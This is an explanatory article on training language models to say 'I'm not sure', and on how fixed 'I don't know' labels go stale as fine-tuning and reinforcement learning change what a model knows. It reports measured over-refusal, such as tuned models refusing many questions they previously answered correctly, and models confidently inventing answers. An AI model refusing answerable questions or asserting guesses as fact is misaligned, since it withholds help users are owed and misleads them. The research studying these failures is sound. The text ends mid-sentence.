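# Training language models to express uncertainty while their knowledge is changing

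## How models are taught to say "I'm not sure", and why the method is circular

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When a user asks it a factual question, it usually produces an answer whether or not it can answer correctly. Its wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations, read as smoothly as its right ones. One remedy is to train the model to reply "I'm not sure" where it would otherwise guess. The developer must then find out which questions the model cannot answer, and this changes during training.

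### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. Most of what the model knows about the world comes from this stage. The resulting base model writes fluently but is poor at conversation. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains that a base model given a question may answer it, continue with more questions, or remark that the question is important, because all of these follow questions in ordinary text.

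Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good reply written by a person or another model, and continue the next-token training on those pairs. The model learns to imitate the replies, so the method is also called behaviour cloning or learning from demonstrations. The datasets can be small. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on 3,468 prompts and replies from Open Assistant, a collection of crowdsourced conversations.

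In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Goldberg points out that this is the harder method, since a single score arrives at the end of a long string of tokens and doesn't show which part earned it. But unlike a written target, which exists before the model has produced anything, a score applies to what the model produces at that moment in its training, and this difference matters a great deal for teaching uncertainty.

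Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. The makers of OLMo 3, an open model, published checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after a round of training on preferred and rejected replies, and after reinforcement learning. Becker and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version of each for short biographies of 500 people. The first checkpoint declined 9 of the requests, the second 200 and the third 229. In the biographies they did write, Wikipedia supported 31%, 46% and 52% of the claims, respectively. Each stage used different data, so we can't tell from these figures what caused the changes. But because the checkpoints differ this much, a claim about what "the model" knows, or admits to not knowing, needs to specify the checkpoint.

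### Abstaining, hedging and stating a probability

The bluntest way for a model to express uncertainty is to abstain, replying "I don't know" instead of answering. The usual method for training this, set out in *R-Tuning* (2023), is to find the questions in the training data that lie beyond the model's knowledge, build a new dataset that separates these from the rest, and fine-tune the model on it. For example, in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024), Wee and Baghdadi have the model complete the question "Where was horse racing's Breeders' Cup held in 1988?" If the completion contains an accepted answer, such as Churchill Downs, that answer becomes the training target. If the model answers California, the target becomes "I don't know".

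A hedge keeps the answer and adds a qualification, as in "I think it was Churchill Downs, but I might be mistaken." *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a way to train models to hedge. The researchers draw ten answers to each question from the base model, measure how much they differ in meaning, and convert the result into one of five confidence levels. Other language models then write sentences that express that level of confidence, and the base model learns to produce them.

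The case for hedging over abstention is that abstention discards many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has a confidence signal of about the quality that published studies report. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Hedging would have let the user see them. But a model can hedge every answer, and then the hedge carries no information.

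The third option is a number: "I'm 70% sure." Numbers have the advantage that anybody with an answer key can check them, and the standard check is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. In symbols, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

A model is calibrated at 80% confidence if 80 of every 100 answers it labels "80% sure" are right. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident by 15. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* explains that overconfidence is harmful because a model that reports 95% certainty but is right half the time gives users no sign that they should look for a second opinion.

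Calibration alone is a weak requirement, however. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust. Suppose a second model expresses 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, 45 of which are right, and 30% confidence in another 50, 15 of which are right. It is also calibrated and has the same 60% accuracy, but its scores show a user which answers to double-check. Yona and colleagues call this ability discrimination.

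Whatever form the uncertainty takes, the recipes above get the training target by testing one checkpoint, usually the base model before fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, people write answers from their own knowledge without testing what the model knows, and the model learns to imitate them. People were already worried about how this affects a model's honesty before these recipes existed.

### Gao, Schulman and Goldberg

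The researcher Leo Gao made the argument in 2021, about imitation in general. A demonstrator acts on information that the model may not have. Write *h* for the hidden information and *x* for what the demonstrator says or does. A model that has to match the demonstrator's behaviour without seeing *h* can only average over the possibilities:

P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*), summed over every possible *h*.

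Sampling from the left-hand side means drawing one *h* at random, with the probability the model assigns it, and then behaving as though *h* were an observed fact. In the Breeders' Cup example, an expert names the racecourse without hedging because the expert knows it. Suppose the model gives Churchill Downs a 40% chance and spreads the rest over other courses. The best possible imitation of the expert names Churchill Downs 40% of the time and another course the rest of the time, always without hedging, even though the model lacks the expert's knowledge.

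Gao pointed out that imitation can also make a model underconfident. When the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model copies expressions of doubt and questions that it doesn't need. Gao's example is a calculator that carries a small penalty for use. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use the calculator too rarely, while one that is better will use it too often. The same model can be overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another. Gao thought overconfidence was more dangerous because it fails silently, whereas underconfidence would mostly waste effort and lead people to underrate the model. The imitation objective doesn't reward calibration, so Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models.

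John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the idea to a much larger audience in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley. The EECS External Relations Group's notice, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advertised the lecture as an account of the work behind ChatGPT. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described the network as containing something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. Training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of Star Wars teaches it to output a fact it already holds. But if the Han Solo spin-off never appeared in pretraining, training the model to answer "Solo" when asked for the film's name teaches it to produce a plausible title when it doesn't know the real one, even though the answer is correct.

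The opposite mismatch trains a model to withhold information it has. The Decoder's report attributes this to training on incorrect answers, which slightly misses the point. Wee and Baghdadi later gave an example involving uncertainty labels. Someone who doesn't know who succeeded Joe Biden writes "I don't know" as the target answer, and a model that has the correct answer is trained to withhold it. In both cases, the people who write the data can't see what information the model contains. To address this, Schulman proposed using demonstrations to teach the model phrases that express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to use them.

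Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, set out the argument in a note the same month, crediting Schulman. Goldberg limited it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, excluding summaries of a supplied text and creative writing. If the model knows the answer in a training example, fine-tuning reinforces the good habit of answering from what it knows. If it doesn't, it may memorise that question and answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalise and learn to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answers. Developers want fine-tuning to generalise, but the harm from this increases as it generalises better.

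Goldberg then extended the argument to training a small public model on a stronger model's replies, a practice that was spreading quickly in 2023. Because the two models hold different facts, the small one will learn to make up answers to questions that only the stronger one could answer. It may also copy the stronger model's "I don't know" on questions it could have answered.

These arguments rested on reasoning, with very little measurement. Goldberg's statement that the core argument "provably holds" is too strong, since it comes without a proof. Two later studies give an idea of how large the problem is. In one, Becker and colleagues split the Open Assistant replies into single claims and tested a 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen 3, on each claim that needed knowledge. The model could recall 79.4% of them. So in an ordinary set of human demonstrations, about one in five of the knowledge-dependent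 claims, or roughly one in eight of all claims, would train the model to assert something it could not reliably produce.

Wee and Baghdadi tested the copying case. They applied their Breeders' Cup procedure to two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which gave them two sets of labels for the same trivia questions. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on each set in turn and tried it on 17,524 new questions. The results after one pass through the data were these:

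| Labels came from | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 7B model itself | 675 | 7,205 | 9,644 |
| the larger 13B model | 1,168 | 8,390 | 7,966 |

Over five passes, the labels borrowed from the larger model produced on average 125% more wrong answers. Part of the increase came from the model answering more often, because the borrowed labels contained fewer "I don't know"s. But the share of wrong answers among those it attempted also rose, from 8.6% to 12.2% in the figures above. The experiment covers one pair of models, and because the larger one mostly knows more, it provides evidence about models inventing answers they don't know but hardly any about them withholding answers they do know.

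### The objection in the comments

Goldberg's note drew a reply that deserves more attention than a comment thread usually gets. A reader with the username KastanDay took Schulman's argument to assume that fine-tuning touches only the last few layers of the network, so that the stored facts stay as they were. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, KastanDay wrote, it changes the facts too, and then it resembles pretraining, which nobody accuses of teaching a model to lie. Another reader agreed and applied this to Schulman's own example: after training on "Solo", the model becomes more likely to say "Solo" the next time, which is exactly what the trainer wanted. A third was sceptical on other grounds, citing OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where supervised models hallucinated less than models that had gone on to reinforcement learning. (Somebody answered that this held only for the largest model,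 and by a small margin.)

Fine-tuning a model on a fact it doesn't know may store that fact in its weights, and need not teach it to invent answers. This has some experimental support. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) changed all the weights of a small model and got it to answer 94.6% of the previously unknown facts in its training set, though it lost other facts in the process. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had already asked whether such training teaches the facts or a habit of inventing in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, where they credit the conjecture that it teaches inventing to Schulman, Gao, Goldberg and others.

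If the reply is right that fine-tuning readily adds facts, an "I don't know" label can become false during training. Suppose a developer finds that the base model cannot name the Han Solo film and writes "I don't know" as the target for that question. The label is true at first, and it cannot teach the model the answer because it doesn't contain the title. But the same dataset may include a plot summary that mentions *Solo* or a question about its director, and a later stage of training may add more such material. Once the model learns the title from one of these, every further pass over the old example trains it to say it doesn't know a title it has learned.

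The reply therefore replaces one problem with another. If fine-tuning adds no facts, training on answers the model doesn't know teaches it to guess, but a careful developer could sort the questions once by whether the model knows the answer, and the sorting would stay valid. The more easily fine-tuning adds facts, the less harm those answers do, but the sooner the sorting goes out of date. Forgetting also makes it out of date, because a confident target that matched the model's knowledge at the start teaches it to guess once it has lost the fact.

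The knowledge boundary separates the questions that a given checkpoint can answer from those it cannot, under a stated test and threshold. A fixed label is a training target set once, from an earlier checkpoint or from human judgement, and never revised. A label is stale when the boundary has moved past its question and the label no longer matches what the current checkpoint knows.

Several groups have met this problem in practice. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) uses the term "dynamic conflict" for questions that the model learns to answer during fine-tuning while their target remains "I don't know". *KARL* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for testing the model offline, before training, and so missing the changes that training makes. Yona and colleagues call the problem a "Bootstrapping Paradox", though it involves no contradiction and "bootstrapping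 problem" would be adequate. They explain that developers cannot avoid it by skipping fine-tuning, because base models learn from authoritative text that seldom admits doubt. The models therefore have to be taught to hedge, usually with a static set of examples.

To write accurate uncertainty labels, a developer first has to find out what the model knows. Training the model on those labels, or on anything else, changes what it knows. The old labels stay in the data, so the model keeps learning from labels that may no longer match its knowledge.

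## What it means for a model to know something, and how training changes it

The usual test of what a model knows looks only at its behaviour. Take one checkpoint, sample *N* answers to a question *q*, mark each right or wrong, and compute the correctness rate:

r(*q*) = number of right answers / *N*.

For labelling purposes, the checkpoint counts as knowing the answer if r(*q*) is above some threshold, often 0.5. Besides the weights, the result depends on how the developer words the prompt, who or what marks the answers, whether the model may reason before it answers, and the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is. At temperature 1 the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to it, while at temperature 0, called greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token.

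Sampling dozens of answers is slow, and users' questions don't come with an answer key, so it would help if the model could predict how often it would be correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict this as P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction was two-thirds. A small extra output added to the network produced the prediction. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated, and it gave a higher P(IK) to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't about 86% of the time. After training on trivia alone, the figure for a story-completion task was only 61%, where 50% is chance.

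A high P(IK) might only mean that the question is easy. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different pretraining data. On questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. The scores therefore depend partly on the particular model, but they seem to measure mostly difficulty. Such a score will be slow to rise when training teaches a model a hard fact. The researchers also fine-tuned the whole network along with the extra output, so the labels described the network as it was before it learned from them.

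### One checkpoint, three boundaries

In their 2024 study of fine-tuning on new knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the single threshold with four grades. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
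|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right under all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but some sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer at all | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

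Under a strict rule that counts only the top row as known, the model knows 24% of the answers. Counting the second row as well gives 47%, and the most lenient rule, one right answer in 170, gives 64%. So for 40% of the questions, whether the training target is an answer or "I don't know" depends on the choice of rule.

After fine-tuning on a natural mix of the four categories, the model answered 98% of new HighlyKnown questions correctly, 68% of MaybeKnown, 14% of WeaklyKnown and 2% of Unknown. The lenient rule would therefore train it to answer WeaklyKnown questions, which it gets wrong about six times in seven, while the strict rule would train it to abstain on MaybeKnown questions, which it gets right about two times in three. A threshold of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise if a wrong answer and a needless abstention are about equally bad, but people also pick thresholds for convenience.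 Kadavath and colleagues sometimes lowered the threshold to 0.25 for a set of mathematical word problems because few questions passed 0.5.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose a model names the right racecourse in 3 samples out of 10. Under a threshold of 0.5 it doesn't know the answer, though it would be unlikely to get the answer right that often if it had learned nothing about the subject. Its association with the right answer is too weak to beat the wrong ones. Choosing the most frequent answer corrects few such cases. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 32 answers and gained very little accuracy. A hedge or a stated probability can convey that the model has about a 30% chance of being right, while an abstention label treats it as having no knowledge at all.

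Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for them by assuming that on a multiple-choice question with *k* options a model either knows the answer or picks at random. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess, and there should be one lucky guess for every *k* − 1 failed ones:

share of lucky answers = (1 − accuracy) / (*k* − 1).

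If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 80% means it knew 73.3% of the answers and guessed another 6.7% correctly. This calculation doesn't show which correct answers were guesses, so it can't correct the label on any single question. Repeating each question with the options shuffled is a better way to find the lucky answers. Models can also guess the answers to some open questions. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model can get right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random. Guessing may also help explain why Gekhman and colleagues classed only 5% of their "Which country is it in?" questions as Unknown, compared with 53% of their "Where was this person born?" questions.

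A model may also answer a question correctly under one phrasing but not another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a fact as known only if the model can answer several versions of the question. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and four questions about each, two in the order of the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A model *knows* a fact if it answers each of the four questions correctly in more than half of eight attempts. It *encodes* the fact if it can supply the missing name when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that name. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly.

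The models failed more often on obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it encoded from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on forward questions and 74% on reversed ones. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but those tests compared overall distributions of scores, in which a fact that appears only under the first wording can cancel one that appears only under the second. A label for a single question is therefore unreliable if it is based on one prompt. For nearly a quarter of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the MaybeKnown category, the greedy answer was right with some worked examples in the prompt and wrong with others.

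The hardest case for the definition is a fact the model can state only after reasoning. When Calderon and colleagues let the same models think before answering, the failures fell from 26–34% to 11–12%, although the questions needed no chain of deductions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length still raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. Much of the rest came from the model recalling related facts before it answered. When those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too.

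Turning reasoning on changes which facts a model can recall, even though its weights stay the same. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) also found that forcing reasoning models to skip their reasoning made recall 6.9% worse on average. An "I don't know" label based on measurements in one mode can therefore be false in the other.

Even a very lenient behavioural test can miss some of what a model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. It also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply the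 correct answer in these cases, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. This kind of knowledge is of little use to someone who will never see the answer. But it means that "unknown" always means "not produced under this test", and later training may lead the model to produce the answer.

### Learning, retrieving and forgetting

Training can move a question between known and unknown by storing a fact the weights did not hold, by making a stored fact easier to produce, or by damaging a fact or the route to it. The first two both raise the rate of correct answers, so researchers distinguish them by testing the model on facts that are not in the training data. If the model improves on those, it can't have learned the answers from that data.

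Models learn most new facts during pretraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this process in small models trained on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. They then stopped improving for a period roughly proportional to the number of people, while they developed the internal mechanism for recalling facts about a person. They learned who was born where only after that, and at the same time they began making confident false statements about people who weren't in the data.

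Fine-tuning adds facts slowly. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of Unknown ones. Performance on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. Across all the runs, a simple formula predicted test accuracy, in per cent, fairly well:

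accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. In a half-and-half mix, learning the whole Unknown half should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The actual fall between the early stopping point and the end of training was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage can be much worse than the average. When every training example was Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% at the early stopping point but only 55.8% at the end of training. Training on HighlyKnown examples for as long left accuracy at 98.4%. Kaplan and colleagues found the same contrast in a different model. Its accuracy on facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts, while training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

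The model may be forgetting the old facts, or it may be picking up the habit of inventing answers that worried Schulman and Goldberg. Gekhman and colleagues favoured the second explanation, because learning unknown locations also hurt answers to seemingly unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. Kaplan and colleagues argue that similar facts interfere with each other. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers. If the cause were being trained to answer without knowing, both kinds should do the same harm. But at a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers.

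They explain this with a model of memory in which each new fact shifts the scores of the answers to an old question by an amount proportional to

(learning rate) × (similarity between the new subject's internal representation and the old one's).

Making the names gradually less realistic reduced the forgetting in the predicted order, from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out the habit of making up countries. A model could learn to do this only for strings that look like place names, which would produce the same pattern.

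Neither experiment shows that the old facts are gone from the weights. Gekhman and colleagues say in a footnote that a model which now answers wrongly may still encode the right answer, and they count it as hallucination either way. The distinction matters for an uncertainty label mostly because a model can later regain access to a fact it still encodes.

Reinforcement learning provides the best evidence that training can make a model better at recalling facts it already holds. Yang and colleagues rewarded three open models for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning first, and removed from the test every question about a fact that also appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, whereas supervised fine-tuning left it at 29.5%. Since the training had not supplied the tested facts, the model must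 have become better at producing what it already held.

Reinforcement learning corrected more errors when the right answer had already appeared often in the model's samples. The researchers took questions that a model had got wrong under greedy decoding and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples drawn before the training. Training corrected about 52% of the failures where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, about 84% where it had appeared 65 times or more, and 6–13% where it had never appeared. With 256 samples per question, the models could find many of the same answers without this training. On SimpleQA, a much harder set where Llama started at 5.4%, the method brought no gain.

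Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, also found that reinforcement learning improved recall of facts outside the training data. They closed most of the gap in recall between ordinary and reasoning models just by prompting the ordinary ones to work through a subject level by level. Reinforcement learning can therefore make an "I don't know" label false even if no new training example mentions its subject, so a developer can't find the labels at risk by searching the new training data for the facts concerned.

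### Which stages move the boundary

Pretraining moves the boundary of what a model knows furthest, because the model starts out knowing nothing. A label of what the model knows would soon be out of date if it came from a checkpoint partway through pretraining. Current methods mostly avoid this by labelling after pretraining. How outdated their labels become depends on how far the boundary moves afterwards.

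A short fine-tuning run on facts a model already knows hardly changes the model. Ordinary instruction data have a less straightforward effect. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies, and tested it on separate facts. Its accuracy began at 82.0% and ended at 79.5%, but the best accuracy in any of their runs was 86.9%, so accuracy rose and fell by more than the small net loss shows. More data can also make the result worse. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples answered factual questions up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240.

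Net changes in accuracy understate how many labels go stale, because a label goes stale whenever the model's answer to that question switches between right and wrong. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the changes question by question, for nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less. Further pretraining on code or mathematics also caused low to moderate forgetting. Reasoning training that started from a base model brought large gains in mathematics and logic, but moderate losses in knowledge and large losses in culture. When it started from an instruction-tuned model and used little data, it caused little gain or loss. The tests were multiple-choice and let the models reason first, so they probably don't detect some cases where a model can still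 recognise a fact but no longer recall it directly.

Comparing a model only at the start and end of training also misses changes in between. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li et al., 2025) tested checkpoints throughout supervised and reinforcement training and found that answers to the same question often switched between right and wrong several times. Up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark were solved at some checkpoint but answered incorrectly at the end. Some of this may be chance. If each checkpoint gets one sampled attempt, a question that the model always has a 50% chance of answering correctly will switch between one checkpoint and the next half the time on average.

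After pretraining, what a model knows changes most during long fine-tuning on new facts, which mostly turns known questions into unknown ones, and during reinforcement learning that rewards factual accuracy, which does the reverse. Reinforcement learning is the more serious problem for "I don't know" labels. Suppose a developer had labelled Yang and colleagues' Natural Questions test set before the reinforcement learning, writing "I don't know" wherever each model's greedy answer was wrong. For Llama, 69.9% of the questions would have received that label. Its accuracy then rose by 16.2 points, so at least 23% of those labels would have been false by the end of training. For the other two models, the figures are at least 18% and 16%.

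## How fixed "I don't know" labels go out of date

The harm from fixed "I don't know" labels depends on how many become outdated during training and what the model learns from those.

### The standard recipe

In the standard method, as in the Breeders' Cup example, researchers keep the answer to each question the initial model gets right, replace the other answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune the same model on the result. Many studies apply this method to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions and answers with 87,622 questions in its training set.

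The main versions differ in how they test whether the model knows an answer. *R-Tuning* takes one answer to each question. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) samples ten and counts the question as known if at least one is right. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also samples ten, but in its main experiments all ten must be right.

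| | Known if | Target for a known question | Target for an unknown question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Tuning* | The only answer is right | Reference answer, then "I am sure" | Reference answer, then "I am unsure" |
| *Alignment for Honesty* | At least 1 of 10 is right | One of the model's own right answers | An apology for being unable to answer |
| Cheng and colleagues | All 10 are right | One of the model's own right answers | A statement that the question is beyond its knowledge |

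These rules can label the same question very differently. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, *Alignment for Honesty* labels the question as known about 89% of the time, *R-Tuning* does so 20% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues' rule almost never does.

For questions the model doesn't know the answer to, the main version of *R-Tuning* trains it to give the right answer and then add "I am unsure". Later studies mostly use the name for a variant that replaces the answer with "I don't know".

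### Four premises and an example

The argument that stale labels teach a model to deny what it knows has four premises:

1. Whether "I don't know" is the right label for a question depends on what the current checkpoint knows.
2. Training changes what the checkpoint knows.
3. The label stays as the developer wrote it.
4. Each training step on the example makes the label more likely, whatever the checkpoint knows.

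Researchers who use the recipe accept the first premise. *Alignment for Honesty* defines an honest reply using a function *k* that equals 1 if a particular version of the model knows the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The labels computed from *k* stay the same for a whole round of training. The researchers noticed that a tuned model can answer questions the earlier version got wrong, either because it has better access to what it knew or because it has learned something new, and they left this for future work. The experiments on learning and forgetting already described support the second premise. The third is true by construction, and it applies to the checks on training too. Cheng and colleagues choose which checkpoint to keep using a validation set whose labels also come from the initial model, so their choice can't account for stale labels.

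The fourth premise follows from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Let *a* be the probability that the model replies "I don't know" to a question *q*. For an example with that label,

loss = −log P("I don't know" | *q*) = −log *a*.

The correctness rate *r* doesn't appear in this formula. The loss is lowest when *a* = 1, whether *r* is 0 or 1.

Suppose a developer samples ten answers to a question, finds that only two are right, and writes "I don't know" as the label. The label is reasonable at this correctness rate of 0.2, but later in training, related examples raise the rate to 0.8. If the model abstains on this question 30% of the time at both points, the loss is the same (−ln 0.3, or about 1.2), and the training step pushes the model towards abstaining both times. If the model ends up abstaining 90% of the time, then for every 100 times users ask the question, its abstentions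 would prevent 72 wrong answers and withhold 18 right ones at a correctness rate of 0.2, but prevent 18 wrong answers and withhold 72 right ones at 0.8.

The push toward abstaining also gets stronger as the model becomes more likely to answer. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of abstaining is −(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability that the model abstains. A model that abstains 30% of the time gets a push of 0.7, and one that abstains 10% of the time gets a push of 0.9. So if learning the answer makes the model less likely to abstain, the stale label pushes it back toward abstaining more strongly. Once the model almost always abstains on the question, the label has little further effect.

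In the main version of *R-Tuning*, the target for an unknown question contains both the right answer and a statement that the model is unsure of it. If the model learns the answer from this example, the statement becomes false. This probably happens to few labels, because *R-Tuning* makes only one pass through the data and fine-tuning adds new facts slowly. But the labels would become less accurate with every further pass.

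None of this shows how the model will treat other questions. It also learns from thousands of labels that are still true, and it might memorise the false ones without generalising from them. Experiments are needed to determine whether stale labels do noticeable damage.

### How much the tuned models over-refuse

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* gives the fullest account of stale labels. It begins its argument by citing a result from Cheng and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions after tuning with the standard recipe.

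The numbers all appear in Cheng and colleagues' paper. The first in each pair is the share of test questions that count as known, meaning that the initial model, Llama-2-7B-chat, got them right ten times out of ten. The second is the share of all questions that the tuned model answered correctly. The initial model's accuracy was probably higher than the first number, because it must also have got some of the other questions right some of the time. In *Utilize the Flow*'s own tests, the same model scored 54.0% on TriviaQA and 29.3% on Natural Questions. The two studies used different prompts, but the true fall in accuracy was probably larger than the quoted one.

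The same results include a more direct measure of over-refusal. The tuned model refused 43% of the known questions, which the initial model had answered correctly ten times in a row. These refusals made up 19.24% of all the TriviaQA test questions. But the tuned model also refused 84% of the unknown questions, and 83% of the answers it still gave were right.

The damage in *Alignment for Honesty* was much smaller. Training with "I don't know" labels lowered Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.71% to 71.30%, and the tuned model refused 9.94% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning on the same 8,000 training questions with reference answers in place of the "I don't know" labels lowered accuracy almost as much, to 71.47%, so the loss of accuracy is hardly evidence against the labels.

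These figures also give slight support to the second premise, because training with fixed labels seems to have moved a fair number of questions from unknown to known. Refusing 9.94% of the questions it used to get right should alone have lowered the model's accuracy by 7.3 points, but accuracy fell by only 2.4. The difference of about 5 points must have come from questions the model used to get wrong, or from replies that combined a right answer with a phrase such as "I'm not able to", which the researchers count as correct and describe as rare.

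*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the "I don't know" variant of *R-Tuning* on Qwen 2.5 7B and found a different kind of damage. Before tuning, the model refused none of the questions it ought to answer, judging by its earlier performance, and got 21.7% of them wrong. Afterwards it refused 10.5% and got 33.6% wrong. Slightly more than half of the lost right answers had therefore become wrong answers, which looks more like damage to the model's knowledge than a habit of abstaining.

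### Static and dynamic conflict

*Utilize the Flow* attributes over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data, and proposes a method called CRaFT to reduce both.

Static conflict occurs when two similar questions have opposite labels. Suppose, for instance, that a model can name the racecourse that held the Breeders' Cup in 1988 but not the one that held it in another year. The recipe tells it to answer one question and abstain on the other, although its internal representations of the two may be nearly identical. What it learns about abstaining on one then carries over to the other. To measure this, the CRaFT researchers compare each "I don't know" question with the most similar question that keeps its answer:

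conflict rate = (number of "I don't know" questions with similarity above a threshold) / (number of "I don't know" questions).

Many conflicting pairs remained even at a strict similarity threshold of 0.97, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. These conflicts exist before training starts and would exist even if the model's knowledge never changed.

One method separates known from unknown questions more clearly by sorting them by certainty as well as correctness. For open questions, it samples ten answers and measures their average similarity. It then keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest. However, this removes questions that the model consistently gets wrong in the same way from the "I don't know" group. Learning to abstain would help users most on those questions, since asking again won't reveal the error.

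Dynamic conflict is the stale-label problem. CRaFT tries to predict which labels will go stale by means of rehearsal training. The researchers make a copy of the initial model and fine-tune it for three passes on 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly, so that the data add as little new knowledge as possible. They then test the copy on every question and calculate

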